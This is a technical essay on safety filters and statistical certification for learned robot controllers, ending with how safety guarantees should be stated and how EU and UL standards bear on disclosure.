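The filter of Kushwaha and Biron is for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. From recordings of the robot's movements, a program fits a *Koopman model*, which describes the state with a longer list of quantities chosen so that their changes are approximately linear. This makes the barrier inequality linear in the action, so the filter can solve a QP even though the robot's real motion is nonlinear. At each step the filter requires

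h⁺ ≥ (1 − γ)h + m,

where h⁺ is the margin that the model predicts for the next step, γ is the share of the margin that may disappear in one step, and m is an allowance for the model's error.

If the real margin at the next step differs from the prediction by at most m, it is at least (1 − γ)h, which cannot be negative when h is not negative now. With slack δ, the lower limit becomes (1 − γ)h − δ, which can be negative. The theorem therefore guarantees safety for one step if the slack is zero and the model's error is at most m.

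The solver's inaccuracy matters little here. Its tolerance is one millionth, and with γ = 0.5, an error of that size on every step could take the margin at most two millionths below zero. The slack penalty is linear with a weight of 1,000. Wherever this penalty is exact, positive slack means no available action satisfied the inequality.

The condition on the model's error was fragile. Kushwaha and Biron chose m to cover 95% of the errors in held-out recordings. They then trained policies with the filter and measured what share of the errors m still covered. The table shows this share for the typical policy and the worst one. It also compares two sets of recordings that differ in how much the recording policy randomly varied its actions.

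| Task | Typical policy, little variation | Typical policy, more variation | Worst policy, little variation | Worst policy, more variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, hovering | 72% | 96% | 3% | 18% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 31% | 93% | 15% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 53% | 0% | 2% |

An allowance designed to cover 95% of errors covered as little as 3% for one hovering policy, because the trained policies acted differently from the policy that made the recordings. If a recorded policy almost always responds to a given state with the same action, a program cannot separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. The resulting model predicts well only for that policy. Adding variation largely solved the problem for the typical quadrotor policy, but not for the running robots, whose contact with the ground is hard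 to model.

Low coverage is dangerous only when the filter has little room to spare, because an error larger than m may do no harm if the chosen action easily satisfies the inequality. Kushwaha and Biron counted the steps on which the room to spare was less than m. These made up 0.0% of steps for the quadrotor following a path in 3D, 18.5% for the cart following a target, 68.7% for Walker and 99.0% for HalfCheetah. For the cart, m covered almost every error on these steps. HalfCheetah broke the inequality on 4.8% of all steps but exceeded its speed limit on almost none. A robot can break the inequality while still some distance from the limit, in which case the failure is only a warning, so a rate based on the inequality differs from one based on the limit.

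The same distinction helps explain Pan and colleagues' results. Their controller calculates an interval for the disturbance and guards against every value inside it. In the simulations, they set the interval to contain the true disturbance with 60% probability, because a wider one made the robot too cautious at first. As the controller learned during the run, the interval contained the true value between 57% and 67% of the time, yet the robot never entered the forbidden region.

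Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "guarantees safety at all time", but they also mention a probability bound, which applies to a single moment. The design demanded 60% safety in the simulations. At that level, if successive control steps were independent, the interval would contain the true value for ten steps in a row, or a tenth of a second, with a probability of only 0.6%. They report achieving 100% safety, but that figure refers to whole runs, while the 60% refers to single moments. The good results are evidence that the controller works in these simulations, and they come from its caution as much as from the proof. Pan and colleagues raised the setting to 90% for flights with a real drone.

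### Which constraints count

Kushwaha and Biron distinguish between protected constraints, which the filter enforces, and the full set of constraints that the benchmark scores. When the quadrotor followed a path in 3D, the filter protected only the altitude limits. The quadrotor stayed within those limits in every episode, but it broke some other limit, such as one on speed or tilt, on 12.6% of steps. A paper could therefore truthfully report either perfect safety or a violation on one step in eight, depending on which constraints it counted.

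The perfect satisfaction rate is also not evidence that the filter works, because the filter changed practically none of the policy's actions in these flights, and in a separate test the same policies had no unsafe episodes even without it. Policies trained with an adjusted penalty weight and no filter also had no altitude violations, and they broke the other limits on 0.0% of steps. This method matches the filter on the protected constraint and is clearly better when all constraints are counted.

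Protecting more constraints can lower the satisfaction rate even when the robot breaks constraints less often. When Kushwaha and Biron added limits on the quadrotor's heading and forward speed to the filter, the share of steps that broke any constraint fell from 12.6% to 10.1%. But the filter could not reliably enforce the new speed limit, so the share of episodes that broke a protected constraint rose from zero to 20.8%. Combining the original filter with an adjusted penalty on all constraints reduced both figures to 0.0%, and the average reward fell only from 213 to 204.

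Two navigation tasks avoid this ambiguity because the filter protects every scored constraint. In Point Circle 2, a robot has to circle inside a square. The filter used slack on 0.3% of steps, and no episode was unsafe. The theorem doesn't cover steps with slack, so the 100% safety rate includes some episodes that stayed safe even though the guarantee had lapsed.

In Point Run 0, the robot runs along a corridor and can push only in the direction it is facing. To avoid a wall, it has to turn before pushing, but the filter checks only one step ahead. By the time the inequality requires a correction, no single action can provide it. The filter used slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26.4% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16.4% for policies trained with an adjusted penalty weight and no filter. A larger allowance m did not help, because it made the inequality harder to satisfy and so increased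 the slack. Policies trained with a fixed penalty were unsafe in only 6.0% of episodes, but they achieved much less of the task, with an average reward of 116 instead of 838.

All these figures are averages over five training runs, and they can differ greatly from the rate of any one policy. Under a modified training method, policies for the cart that follows a target broke a protected constraint in 18% of episodes on average. One of the five policies did so in 92% of its episodes, which accounts for nearly all of that average. A developer who deploys one of these policies therefore gets one that either almost never breaks the constraint or almost always does.

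### The withdrawn claims

In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Kushwaha and Biron reported "zero constraint violations" for the cart and described the filter as a promising step toward certifiable safety. They later audited the study, repeated it in full and replaced the earlier versions. An appendix lists the claims that the corrected study does not support.

| Withdrawn claim | What the corrected study found |
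|---|---|
| Zero constraint violations in the cart tasks | With the earlier training method, one type of filtered policy broke a constraint on about 14% of steps |
| 96.8% fewer violations for the quadrotor following a path | The benchmark had started runs outside the tilt limit, and the path itself required speeds over the limit on 41% of its steps |
| Formal safety at every step at no cost in performance | The guarantee depends on zero slack and on m covering the model's error |
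| The size of m predicts how well the filter works | For the same m, coverage ranged from 0.003 to 0.95 depending on the policy |
| Theorems giving a probability of safety for one step or a whole episode | The theorems assumed that errors in use resemble the recorded ones, and there were too few recordings |

The 96.8% figure in the quadrotor result depended partly on mistakes in the benchmark, which set constraints that the controller could not meet. A quadrotor that starts outside its tilt limit has broken the constraint before the controller acts. If the path requires too much speed, the quadrotor must either leave the path or break the speed limit. In the corrected study, which used safe starting positions and a path that the quadrotor could follow within its limits, the quadrotor never violated its altitude limit but violated other constraints on 12.6% of steps.

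The theorem for whole episodes failed for a reason already worked out in an early version. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and two constraints, and the developer wants a 98% probability that m covers every error. The usual method divides the permitted 2% equally among the 2,000 chances to fail, so each error may exceed m with a probability of at most 0.001%. But with 2,000 recorded errors, setting m to the largest one guarantees only that a new error will exceed it with a probability of at most about 0.05%. The formula therefore sets m to infinity, and no action can satisfy the inequality. A useful guarantee would need around 100,000 recorded errors, all from the policy the robot uses.

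In the revised results for the cart, policies trained with an improved method and then filtered had no protected violations in normal conditions, so the original claim is now true, but of a different system. Kushwaha and Biron also replaced the withdrawn theorems with a statistical test of the finished policy on fresh episodes. The corrected paper is more useful to an engineer than the early one because it shows which conditions failed and how often.

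### What zero failures allow

A developer who observes no failures can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

For example, a system that fails in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

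| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate compatible with them at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Kim writes that demonstrations of safety often rest on 10 to 100 trials. On that evidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% for 10 trials and 3% for 100. Kim adds that even a system with a million successes can fail on its next run if nobody has proved that it stays in its safe set. This is correct, but a million successes would still be strong evidence that failures are rare. A single collision, however, proves that a filter's settings are not valid for the test conditions.

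Pooling results gives a tighter upper limit on the failure rate, but only on the average across the pooled settings or policies. With γ at 1 or 2, Kim's robot had no collisions at any of the five top speeds, which makes 1,000 clean trials over ten settings. At 95% confidence, the average failure rate across the ten settings is therefore at most 0.3%, but the limit for any single setting is still 3%. In Point Circle 2, Kushwaha and Biron tested five policies in 50 normal episodes each, and all 250 episodes were clean. The average failure rate of the five policies is therefore at most 1.2%, but the limit for each policy is 5.8%.

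Counting steps instead of episodes does not provide more evidence. The steps within an episode are not independent, since they share a starting position, a route and a set of obstacles. A hundred clean episodes of 1,000 steps therefore give the developer only 100 independent observations. Entering all 100,000 steps in the formula would give a limit of 0.003% per step, which the data do not support.

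The formula also assumes the robot will face the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. In normal conditions, the filtered quadrotor in the study by Kushwaha and Biron never broke its altitude limits. When they made it 5% heavier, it sank below the lower limit in every episode, even when the filter used an exact model of the original quadrotor.

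## Certification by testing, and returning no certificate

A developer who fixes the rules of a test before collecting any data can use fresh test episodes to guarantee an upper limit on the probability that an episode is unsafe. The guarantee holds even if the filter's model of the machine is wrong, because it depends only on what happened in the test. If the machine fails the test, the developer gets no certificate, but doesn't have to loosen the constraint.

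### The ordered test

Kushwaha and Biron designed such a test for their Koopman filter, whose allowance m for model error had proved unreliable. A larger m normally makes the filter more cautious, so they test several multiples of it:

1. Fix the acceptable risk (5% of episodes), the permitted chance of a wrong certificate (also 5%), the number of episodes per test, and an ordered list of multiples: 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.
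2. Freeze the trained policy and run it on new episodes, using the first multiple of m.
3. Count the episodes in which the machine broke a protected constraint at any step.
4. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few unsafe episodes, or fewer, if the true risk were exactly 5%. If this probability is at most 5%, the multiple passes.
5. After a pass, test the next multiple on another set of new episodes. At the first failure, stop and return the last multiple that passed. If the very first multiple fails, return no certificate.

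The table shows how many unsafe episodes the test allows and how likely a controller is to pass, depending on its true risk.

| New episodes | Most unsafe episodes allowed | Passes if true risk is 1% | Passes if true risk is 3% | Passes if true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 19% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 8 | over 99% | 45% | 3.4% |

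A controller with a true risk of 3% is within the limit, but it fails a 300-episode test more often than it passes. Developers who want a certificate therefore need either a controller whose risk is well below the limit or many more episodes.

The stopping rule keeps the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 5%, rather than the 30% that adding up a 5% chance for each of the six multiples would suggest. Consider the first multiple on the list whose true risk is above 5%. Every multiple before it is within the limit, so returning one of those is not an error. To return this multiple or any later one, the developer must first test this one and see it pass, because a failure would end the procedure. A wrong certificate therefore requires this test to pass, and because the test uses new episodes, the probability of that is at most 5%, whatever happened in the earlier tests.

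The proof assumes that the episodes are independent. It does not assume an accurate model, or even that larger multiples are safer.

### Results and a second attempt

Kushwaha and Biron trained 80 policies with the filter, tested them on 300 episodes per multiple, and certified 68. They then ran each certified policy on another 200 episodes. The worst was unsafe in 4.0% of those episodes, which is within the limit.

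All 12 policies that received no certificate were trained with PPO to fly quadrotors, across three tasks. On one task, PPO policies were unsafe in about 7% of episodes on average, so refusing a certificate was generally right. On the other two, the average was about 3%, too close to the limit for 300 episodes to show whether a policy exceeded it.

For policies trained with soft actor-critic, certification did not reduce the return (total reward per episode) on the cart and quadrotor tasks, where the policies passed even with no allowance. Of the two running robots, Walker exceeded its speed limit in about 80% of episodes with the original m. Doubling or quadrupling m reduced this to 0.1%, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318. The certified robot was safe largely because it moved slowly. HalfCheetah's return fell less, from 2,710 to 1,878. Testing only the original m on 200 episodes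 would have certified 6 of the 20 policies for these two robots, whereas the ordered test certified all 20.

The test also works for policies trained without the filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed by themselves and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added a filter whose caution they could adjust.

On the cart tasks, every policy failed at the first multiple, 8, because the allowance was so large that no action could satisfy all the filter's constraints. The procedure stopped there without testing the smaller multiples, which might have passed. Kushwaha and Biron then fixed a second list (1, 0.5 and 0), collected new episodes, and certified all 20 cart policies, which are included in the 68.

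The second attempt gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. Each attempt has a probability of up to 5% of wrongly certifying it, so the total can reach about 10%. Using new episodes makes the second test valid by itself, but the first test could still have produced a wrong certificate. With 20 attempts, the probability of at least one wrong certificate could reach 64%.

The risk of issuing a wrong certificate also grows with the number of policies tested. The chance is at most 5% for each of the 60 policies on other tasks and at most 10% for each of the 20 cart policies, so the theorem allows up to five wrong certificates on average across the study. The additional episodes showed no sign of any.

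### Algorithms that return no solution

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) give the learning algorithm itself the option to return no solution. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if the probability that it returns a harmful solution is at most a value the user chooses, such as 5%. The user also defines what counts as harmful.

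The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the candidate's harm, as in the language-model training of Chittepu and colleagues. If this limit is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The test uses separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data would also look safe when tested on the same data.

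If a developer collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return a solution that is harmful by the user's definition. The 5% is not the probability that a particular solution is harmful, since any one solution either meets that definition or doesn't.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the work, explains why a penalty cannot replace the safety test. A solution may show no harm in a small sample and still do a lot of harm on new data. Increasing the penalty weight does not help in that case, because the sample contains no harm to penalise.

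The safety test can require a lot of data. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measure of harm with a known range. If harm lies between 0 and 1, the upper limit after n trials at 95% confidence is

average observed harm + √(ln 20 / 2n).

Even with no observed harm, this takes 600 trials to fall to 5%. The exact test in the table needs 59 trials, but it works only for yes-or-no outcomes. Thomas and colleagues therefore also use approximate methods such as Student's t-test, and call the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian because their guarantee is only approximate.

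A quasi-Seldonian algorithm was tested on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It could change the rule for calculating insulin doses before meals only if the data gave enough confidence that the change would not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed rules that made it more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Until it had enough data, it left the existing rule in place.

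*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to the settings of a model that is already trained, such as how confident a classifier must be before it reports an object. The method treats each setting as unsafe until the data provide enough evidence that it is safe. The developer may choose any setting on the resulting list of certified ones. The list can be empty, because some models cannot meet some limits on some data.

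Kushwaha and Biron's ordered test adapts this method. Angelopoulos and colleagues can test every setting on the same data because a classifier's threshold doesn't affect which images it receives. But a robot's filter affects where the robot goes, so each multiple of m must be tested on its own episodes.

*Learn then Test* also offers a better way to handle the cart. The developer can start at several points on the list if they are fixed in advance and the permitted error is divided among them. Starting at both 8 and 1 would allow 2.5% for each, keeping the total at 5%, and would lower the maximum number of unsafe episodes allowed in 300 from 8 to 7.

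### When the most cautious setting is not safe enough

*Conformal risk control* also uses data to choose a setting, but it normally returns one every time. It takes the least cautious setting for which

total loss on n recorded cases + 1 ≤ (n + 1) × limit,

where the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1. With 99 recorded cases and a limit of 5%, a setting may fail on four of them. The ordered test allows only one failure in 100, because it provides a stronger guarantee. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, conformal risk control limits an average taken over both the next case and the recorded data. The setting that a developer actually gets may therefore have a risk above 5%, as long as other possible data sets would have led to safer ones.

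The theorem requires the recorded cases and the next one to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability distribution does not depend on their order. It also assumes that more caution never increases the loss and that the most cautious setting meets the limit. The last assumption is easy to satisfy in many prediction problems. For example, a program that marks possible tumours on a scan can mark the entire scan, which would be useless in practice but would include every tumour.

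*NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to controllers built from written requirements, states that the most conservative setting must meet the risk limit in every case. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a loss of at most 0.05 in every case must be 0, so the developer needs a setting that never causes a collision before the theorem can guarantee a collision rate of at most 5%. A controller may have no such setting. If a pedestrian walks into a robot faster than the robot can retreat, they will collide even at the robot's most cautious setting.

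Suppose the most cautious setting crashes in 12% of cases. Less cautious settings crash at least as often, so any setting the method returns has a risk of at least 12%. If no setting passes, the method usually defaults to the most cautious one. The developer then has a controller with a nominal limit of 5% and a true risk of 12%, with no warning in the output. The ordered test would almost certainly not certify this controller.

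The assumption about caution can also fail, as it did in the cart example, where a larger allowance made the constraints conflict. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the method relies on this assumption when it stops at the first setting that passes, and that the assumption may not hold when the setting changes a machine's behaviour.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives an example of the consequences. Suppose the most cautious of 100 settings has a risk of exactly 5%, the other 99 each have a risk of 10%, and failures under different settings are independent. With 99 recorded cases, each of the riskier settings has only a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. But the chance that at least one of them passes is 92%, which raises the average risk to 9.6%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption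 about caution but adds an error term that shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee still assumes that some setting has zero loss in every case.

### A long-run error rate

The methods so far choose a setting before deployment. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter while the machine runs. A neural network estimates the safety of each action that the normal controller proposes. Because the network makes errors, the filter subtracts an allowance from each estimate. If the result is too low, the filter switches to a backup policy that maximises the same network's estimate.

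After every step, a new observation gives an updated safety estimate. If the earlier estimate was too optimistic by more than the allowance, the step counts as an error and the filter becomes more cautious. Otherwise it becomes slightly less cautious. With a target of 10%, one error offsets nine steps without an error, so the increases and decreases in caution balance when 10% of steps are errors.

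Huriot and colleagues prove that the share of errors approaches the target over time, which they call "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". The theorem still allows errors to occur together at the worst moment. How soon the guarantee becomes useful depends on the settings. With a target and starting value of 10% and a learning rate of 0.05, the share of errors after T steps can differ from 10% by up to 19/T, so it could be as high as 29% after 100 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

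The theorem counts errors by comparing one output of the neural network with another, so it does not limit collisions if the network is wrong about what is dangerous. After many errors, the allowance can become infinite. The filter then always uses the backup policy, and the step cannot count as an error even if the backup policy leads to a collision. Huriot and colleagues claim only that the backup is the safest policy the network can provide, not that it is safe. In two simulated driving tasks, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

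Adaptation can be combined with certification if they happen at different times. Kushwaha and Biron used the same kind of update for the running robots' allowance during training. Walker exceeded its speed limit on 2.4% of steps with the update and 31.9% without it. They froze the allowance before certification because their theorem covers only a controller that no longer changes.

### One policy in one environment

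The restriction to a frozen controller is a serious limitation for systems that keep learning, because every update requires a new test. A change in the environment also voids the certificate. For example, the soft actor-critic policies that failed with the 5% heavier quadrotor had all passed the test in normal conditions.

A developer can include such changes in the test. In another experiment, each episode randomly used either normal conditions or one of five disturbances, such as extra weight or a delayed command. The ordered test certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies under this mixture, and none was unsafe in more than 4.0% of additional episodes. However, some certified policies were unsafe in up to 16% of the episodes with extra weight. The certificate limits the average risk over the mixture, so an operator whose quadrotor always carries a heavy load may face a much higher risk than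 5%.

The episodes in these experiments also came from a simulator. The theorem doesn't rely on the filter's model of the robot, but applying the certificate to a real robot means trusting the simulator. Real trials would remove the need for that trust, but a controller could pass with violations in up to 8 of 300 trials. Starting with the most cautious setting limits the damage only if caution makes the robot safer. Certifying against very rare harms would take an impractical number of trials.

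Within its scope, though, the certificate covers steps that use slack, because the test counts their consequences. The barrier theorem does not cover these steps. In the navigation task Point Circle 2, where the filters occasionally used slack, all ten policies trained with the filter passed the ordered test. In Point Run 0, where slack was much more common, none of the five soft actor-critic policies passed.

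### Acting after a refusal

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that someone may still have to act when an algorithm returns no solution. Their method works best where an existing procedure can continue, and they write that it "may not be viable" where some other decision is unavoidable. They also define returning no solution as satisfying every constraint, so an algorithm that never returns a solution is Seldonian. They expect designers to avoid this by giving that outcome a low performance score.

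In the diabetes example, the patient keeps the existing insulin rule if the algorithm finds no solution. The constraint only requires a new rule to be no worse than the old one, so returning no solution can leave a patient on a dangerous treatment without violating it. The guarantee only covers harm from changing the treatment, so the doctor remains responsible if the existing one causes harm.

The objection is strongest for a machine that is already moving. If a car is 30 m from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s, its controller cannot return "no solution" and wait for more data, so it needs a fallback. Returning no certificate is much more useful before deployment, because the developer can still collect more episodes, fit stronger brakes, lower the top speed or keep the machine out of service.

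## What an accurate guarantee statement should contain

A buyer often has only the developer's description of a proof or test result to go on. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied how researchers write such descriptions. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on computer-controlled machines and extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them.

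### What published guarantees leave out

Li and colleagues distinguish an *abstract guarantee*, which is about a model and the data that went into it, from an *operational guarantee*, which is about a real machine in its real surroundings. A theorem can establish the first. The second follows only if the assumptions connecting the model to the machine are true:

abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

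If a wet road weakens a car's brakes, the theorem about the model is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the car.

The survey labels each assumption by its subject, and some assumptions have several labels. There are 637 labels in total.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model represents the machine | 35.5% |
| Whether the model matches the machine | 14.3% |
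| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |
| Starting or permitted states | 6.0% |
| Actuator limits | under 6% |
| Neural networks | about 4% |

These percentages are shares of labels rather than papers, but they limit how many papers can have stated each kind of assumption. Fewer than 6% of the 637 labels, or at most 38, concern actuators, so at least 66 of the 104 papers have no labelled assumption about actuators. By the same arithmetic, at least 50 papers have none about sensing or perception, and at least 78 have none about neural networks.

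The figure for actuators bears only indirectly on Kim's charge that papers often assume a safe action exists without checking the machine's limits, because the survey covers much more than barrier functions. Li and colleagues also warn that their broadest label, for how the model represents the machine, may include assumptions that belonged under narrower ones, and that authors may omit assumptions to save space. Some of the 78 papers presumably involve no neural network.

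Safety accounts for 27% of the guarantee labels, the largest share, while only 4% concern recovering from faults or degrading gracefully. Researchers therefore seldom prove anything about what happens after something goes wrong, which is when a relaxed constraint matters.

Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. State whether the guarantee depends on where the machine starts. If it does, give the shape and size of the set of starting states, and show how the result changes with that size.
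2. State how good the sensing has to be, for example the largest delay or the smallest share of obstacles detected, and test how the result changes when it is worse.
3. Give measurable limits for any neural network, such as how sharply its output can change with its input.
4. Name each source of chance, and set one limit for bad luck in collecting the data and another for bad luck in operation.

The ordered test of Kushwaha and Biron, which sets separate limits on unsafe episodes and on wrong certificates, already has the form the fourth recommendation describes. For the second recommendation, Li and colleagues cite a paper by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof holds as long as no more than a fixed number of sensor readings go missing in any window of a given length. An engineer can check that condition while the machine runs.

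Kim adds three rules for barrier functions. Authors should state the safe set, the range of states where the claim applies, and whether it holds continuously or only at sampled instants. They should call h a candidate barrier function until someone has verified it. They should also show that an allowed action exists throughout that range under the actuators' limits. Neither list requires authors to say what the machine does when no allowed action exists.

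### Eight elements

A full statement needs eight elements, each of which prevents a particular error.

A guarantee statement should name the constrained quantity, its limit and the set of states in which the machine is supposed to stay. Otherwise a reader may mistake a proof about one limit for a proof about all of them. The quadrotor, for example, always kept to its altitude limits but broke another limit on one step in eight.

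A guarantee statement should specify the starting states from which the guarantee holds. Otherwise, a reader may apply it to a car travelling at 20 m/s toward a wall 30 m away, which satisfies its distance constraint but will still crash. The starting states also matter when comparing methods, because Li and colleagues note that two "robust" methods can cover regions that do not overlap.

The statement should give its *assumptions* as numbers that someone can check, such as a minimum braking rate or a maximum delay. Li and colleagues did not count assumptions that nothing could prove false, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", and developers should leave them out too. The statement should also include assumptions about software. Kim points out that the barrier theorem needs commands that vary smoothly enough with the state, whereas a QP solver's output can jump when a different constraint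 becomes active. Without a list of assumptions, people apply a theorem to a machine that does not meet them.

The statement should specify whether the controller relaxes the constraints with slack variables, switches to a backup, waits for a person or returns nothing when it cannot meet them. Otherwise, many readers will assume that the machine stops. The Cruise car stopped but then pulled over with a woman underneath it.

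The developer should state what is still guaranteed when the constraints cannot be met, such as a maximum overshoot, a stopping distance or a return to the safe set. If a proof covers only a widened limit, the developer should give the original limit beside it so that readers don't confuse the two. If nothing is guaranteed, the developer should state that too, because readers otherwise tend to assume that the whole guarantee still holds.

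The statement should report how often the robot violates its constraints and the size of the largest violation, not the average. Frequency alone would make a robot that strays by 3 mm for most of a run look worse than one that strays by 25 cm for half of it.

A guarantee statement should give the unit, denominator and confidence bound for every percentage it reports. One test can yield several correct rates, so readers may assume the most flattering unit if none is given. The bound is needed because ten clean runs give the same percentage as ten thousand.

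A guarantee statement should name the events that cancel the guarantee, such as a software update or a heavier load. Otherwise operators may keep relying on the guarantee after its assumptions stop being true. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) includes this problem among three ways a safety argument can fall short: weak evidence, gaps in the reasoning, and design assumptions that stop being true in operation, for instance because the environment changes.

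### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company advertises a warehouse delivery robot with the sentence "our controller guarantees safety, with 99.8% constraint satisfaction". This example is invented, including all the figures below.

The robot has a top speed of 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² or more. People can always walk up to a parked robot, so no controller can guarantee a minimum distance from them. The company's constraint is that the robot must not be moving while a person is within 0.5 m of it.

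From top speed, the robot needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 m in that second. The brakes take 0.1 s to respond, during which the gap shrinks by 0.36 m. Adding the required half metre gives 3.46 m, so a robot at top speed can meet the constraint if the nearest person is at least that far away. The distance needed is shorter at lower speeds, and the robot's filter brakes early enough to maintain it.

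However, a person can step out from behind a rack 3 m from the robot. No action then satisfies the filter's condition, and the robot brakes as hard as it can. This happened in 120 of 1,000 one-minute test runs, once in each. The person usually stopped, turned aside or walked slowly enough for the robot to stop in time, but in 12 runs the robot was still moving when the person was half a metre away.

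A full statement would contain the following.

| Element | Statement for the robot |
|---|---|
| Constraint and set | The robot does not move while a person is within 0.5 m. At 2 m/s, the safe set requires the nearest person to be at least 3.46 m away, and less at lower speeds. |
| Starting states | At rest, anywhere in the warehouse. |
| Assumptions | The floor is dry and level, the load is at most 100 kg, and the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² within 0.1 s. People move at 1.6 m/s or less. The scanner detects everyone in its line of sight, and nobody comes into view closer than the safe distance. |
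| Behaviour under infeasibility | The robot brakes fully until it stops. |
| Still guaranteed then | If the assumptions about the floor, load, brakes and scanner hold, the robot stops within 1.2 m and 1.1 s of the person coming into view. It may touch the person. |
| How often and how far | The filter had no acceptable action in 120 of 1,000 runs. In 12 of those runs the robot broke the constraint, moving at up to 0.5 m/s when the person was 0.5 m away. It touched nobody. |
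| Unit, denominator and bound | A run is a one-minute trip, and the count includes every run. At 95% confidence for each figure and the same mix of traffic, the filter has no acceptable action in at most 14% of runs, the robot breaks the constraint in at most 1.9%, and it touches someone in at most 0.3%. Ceiling cameras measured the distances. |
| End of validity | Any software update or new rack layout, a monthly brake test below 2 m/s², or more than 140 infeasible runs in any 1,000. |

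The ceiling cameras matter because the robot's own log would show no relaxation for a person whom its scanner missed.

The advertised 99.8% is the share of control steps in which the filter found an acceptable action. The controller runs ten times a second, and the tests had 600,000 steps. Each of the 120 emergency stops took ten steps, or 1,200 in total. The constraint itself failed on far fewer steps. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s stops in a quarter of a second, so the 12 violations lasted at most 36 steps in total, and the company could truthfully have advertised 99.99%. Of the runs, 98.8% had no violation and 88% had no relaxation, and the original guarantee can apply only to that 88%.

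### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these disclosures for high-risk AI systems. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI with certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

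The warehouse robot comes under different rules because the same regulation took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI used as a safety component, which includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people. A learned safety filter fits this description well. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's, so the Act's text is the best available guide to them.

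The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health and safety. On a natural reading, a maker who knows that people step out from behind racks would have to mention it. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how the operator can collect and interpret the system's logs. If the logs include slack or emergency stops, an operator could calculate the relaxation rate without the maker's help.

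The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. It accepts "backup or fail-safe plans" as a way to make a system robust, but does not require reporting how often the system uses them. Neither article mentions relaxation, so a maker could describe the blind corners in words, declare 99.8% as the metric and leave out the 120 emergency stops. *Recital 74* urges providers to communicate performance "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". That counts against the company's slogan, but a recital helps interpret a law and creates no duty of its own.

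More detailed requirements could come from the technical standards that support the Act. A maker who follows these *harmonised standards* is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The standards still in development could define a relaxation rate as a measure of robustness. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish a voluntary template for monitoring products after sale, which could include the same figure.

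UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, governs how a developer argues that a product is safe. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said when the first edition appeared in 2020, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL, its publisher, states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A developer could therefore conform to it with a relaxation rate of 12% or 0.12%.

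UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each linked to a claim in the safety argument so that operating data can show the claim to be false. The robot's maker might claim that at most 14% of runs are infeasible and count the infeasible runs each week. This is a good way to report relaxation, but it works only if the developer makes a claim about relaxation. If the developer assumes in the safety argument that the filter is infallible, there is no such claim to monitor, although an assessor might well object to the gap. None of these descriptions of UL 4600 lists the relaxation rate as a required indicator.

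ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, so it would not apply to the warehouse robot. The organization sells the text, so a customer told that a vehicle conforms to it has to buy a copy to learn what the maker had to disclose.

### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

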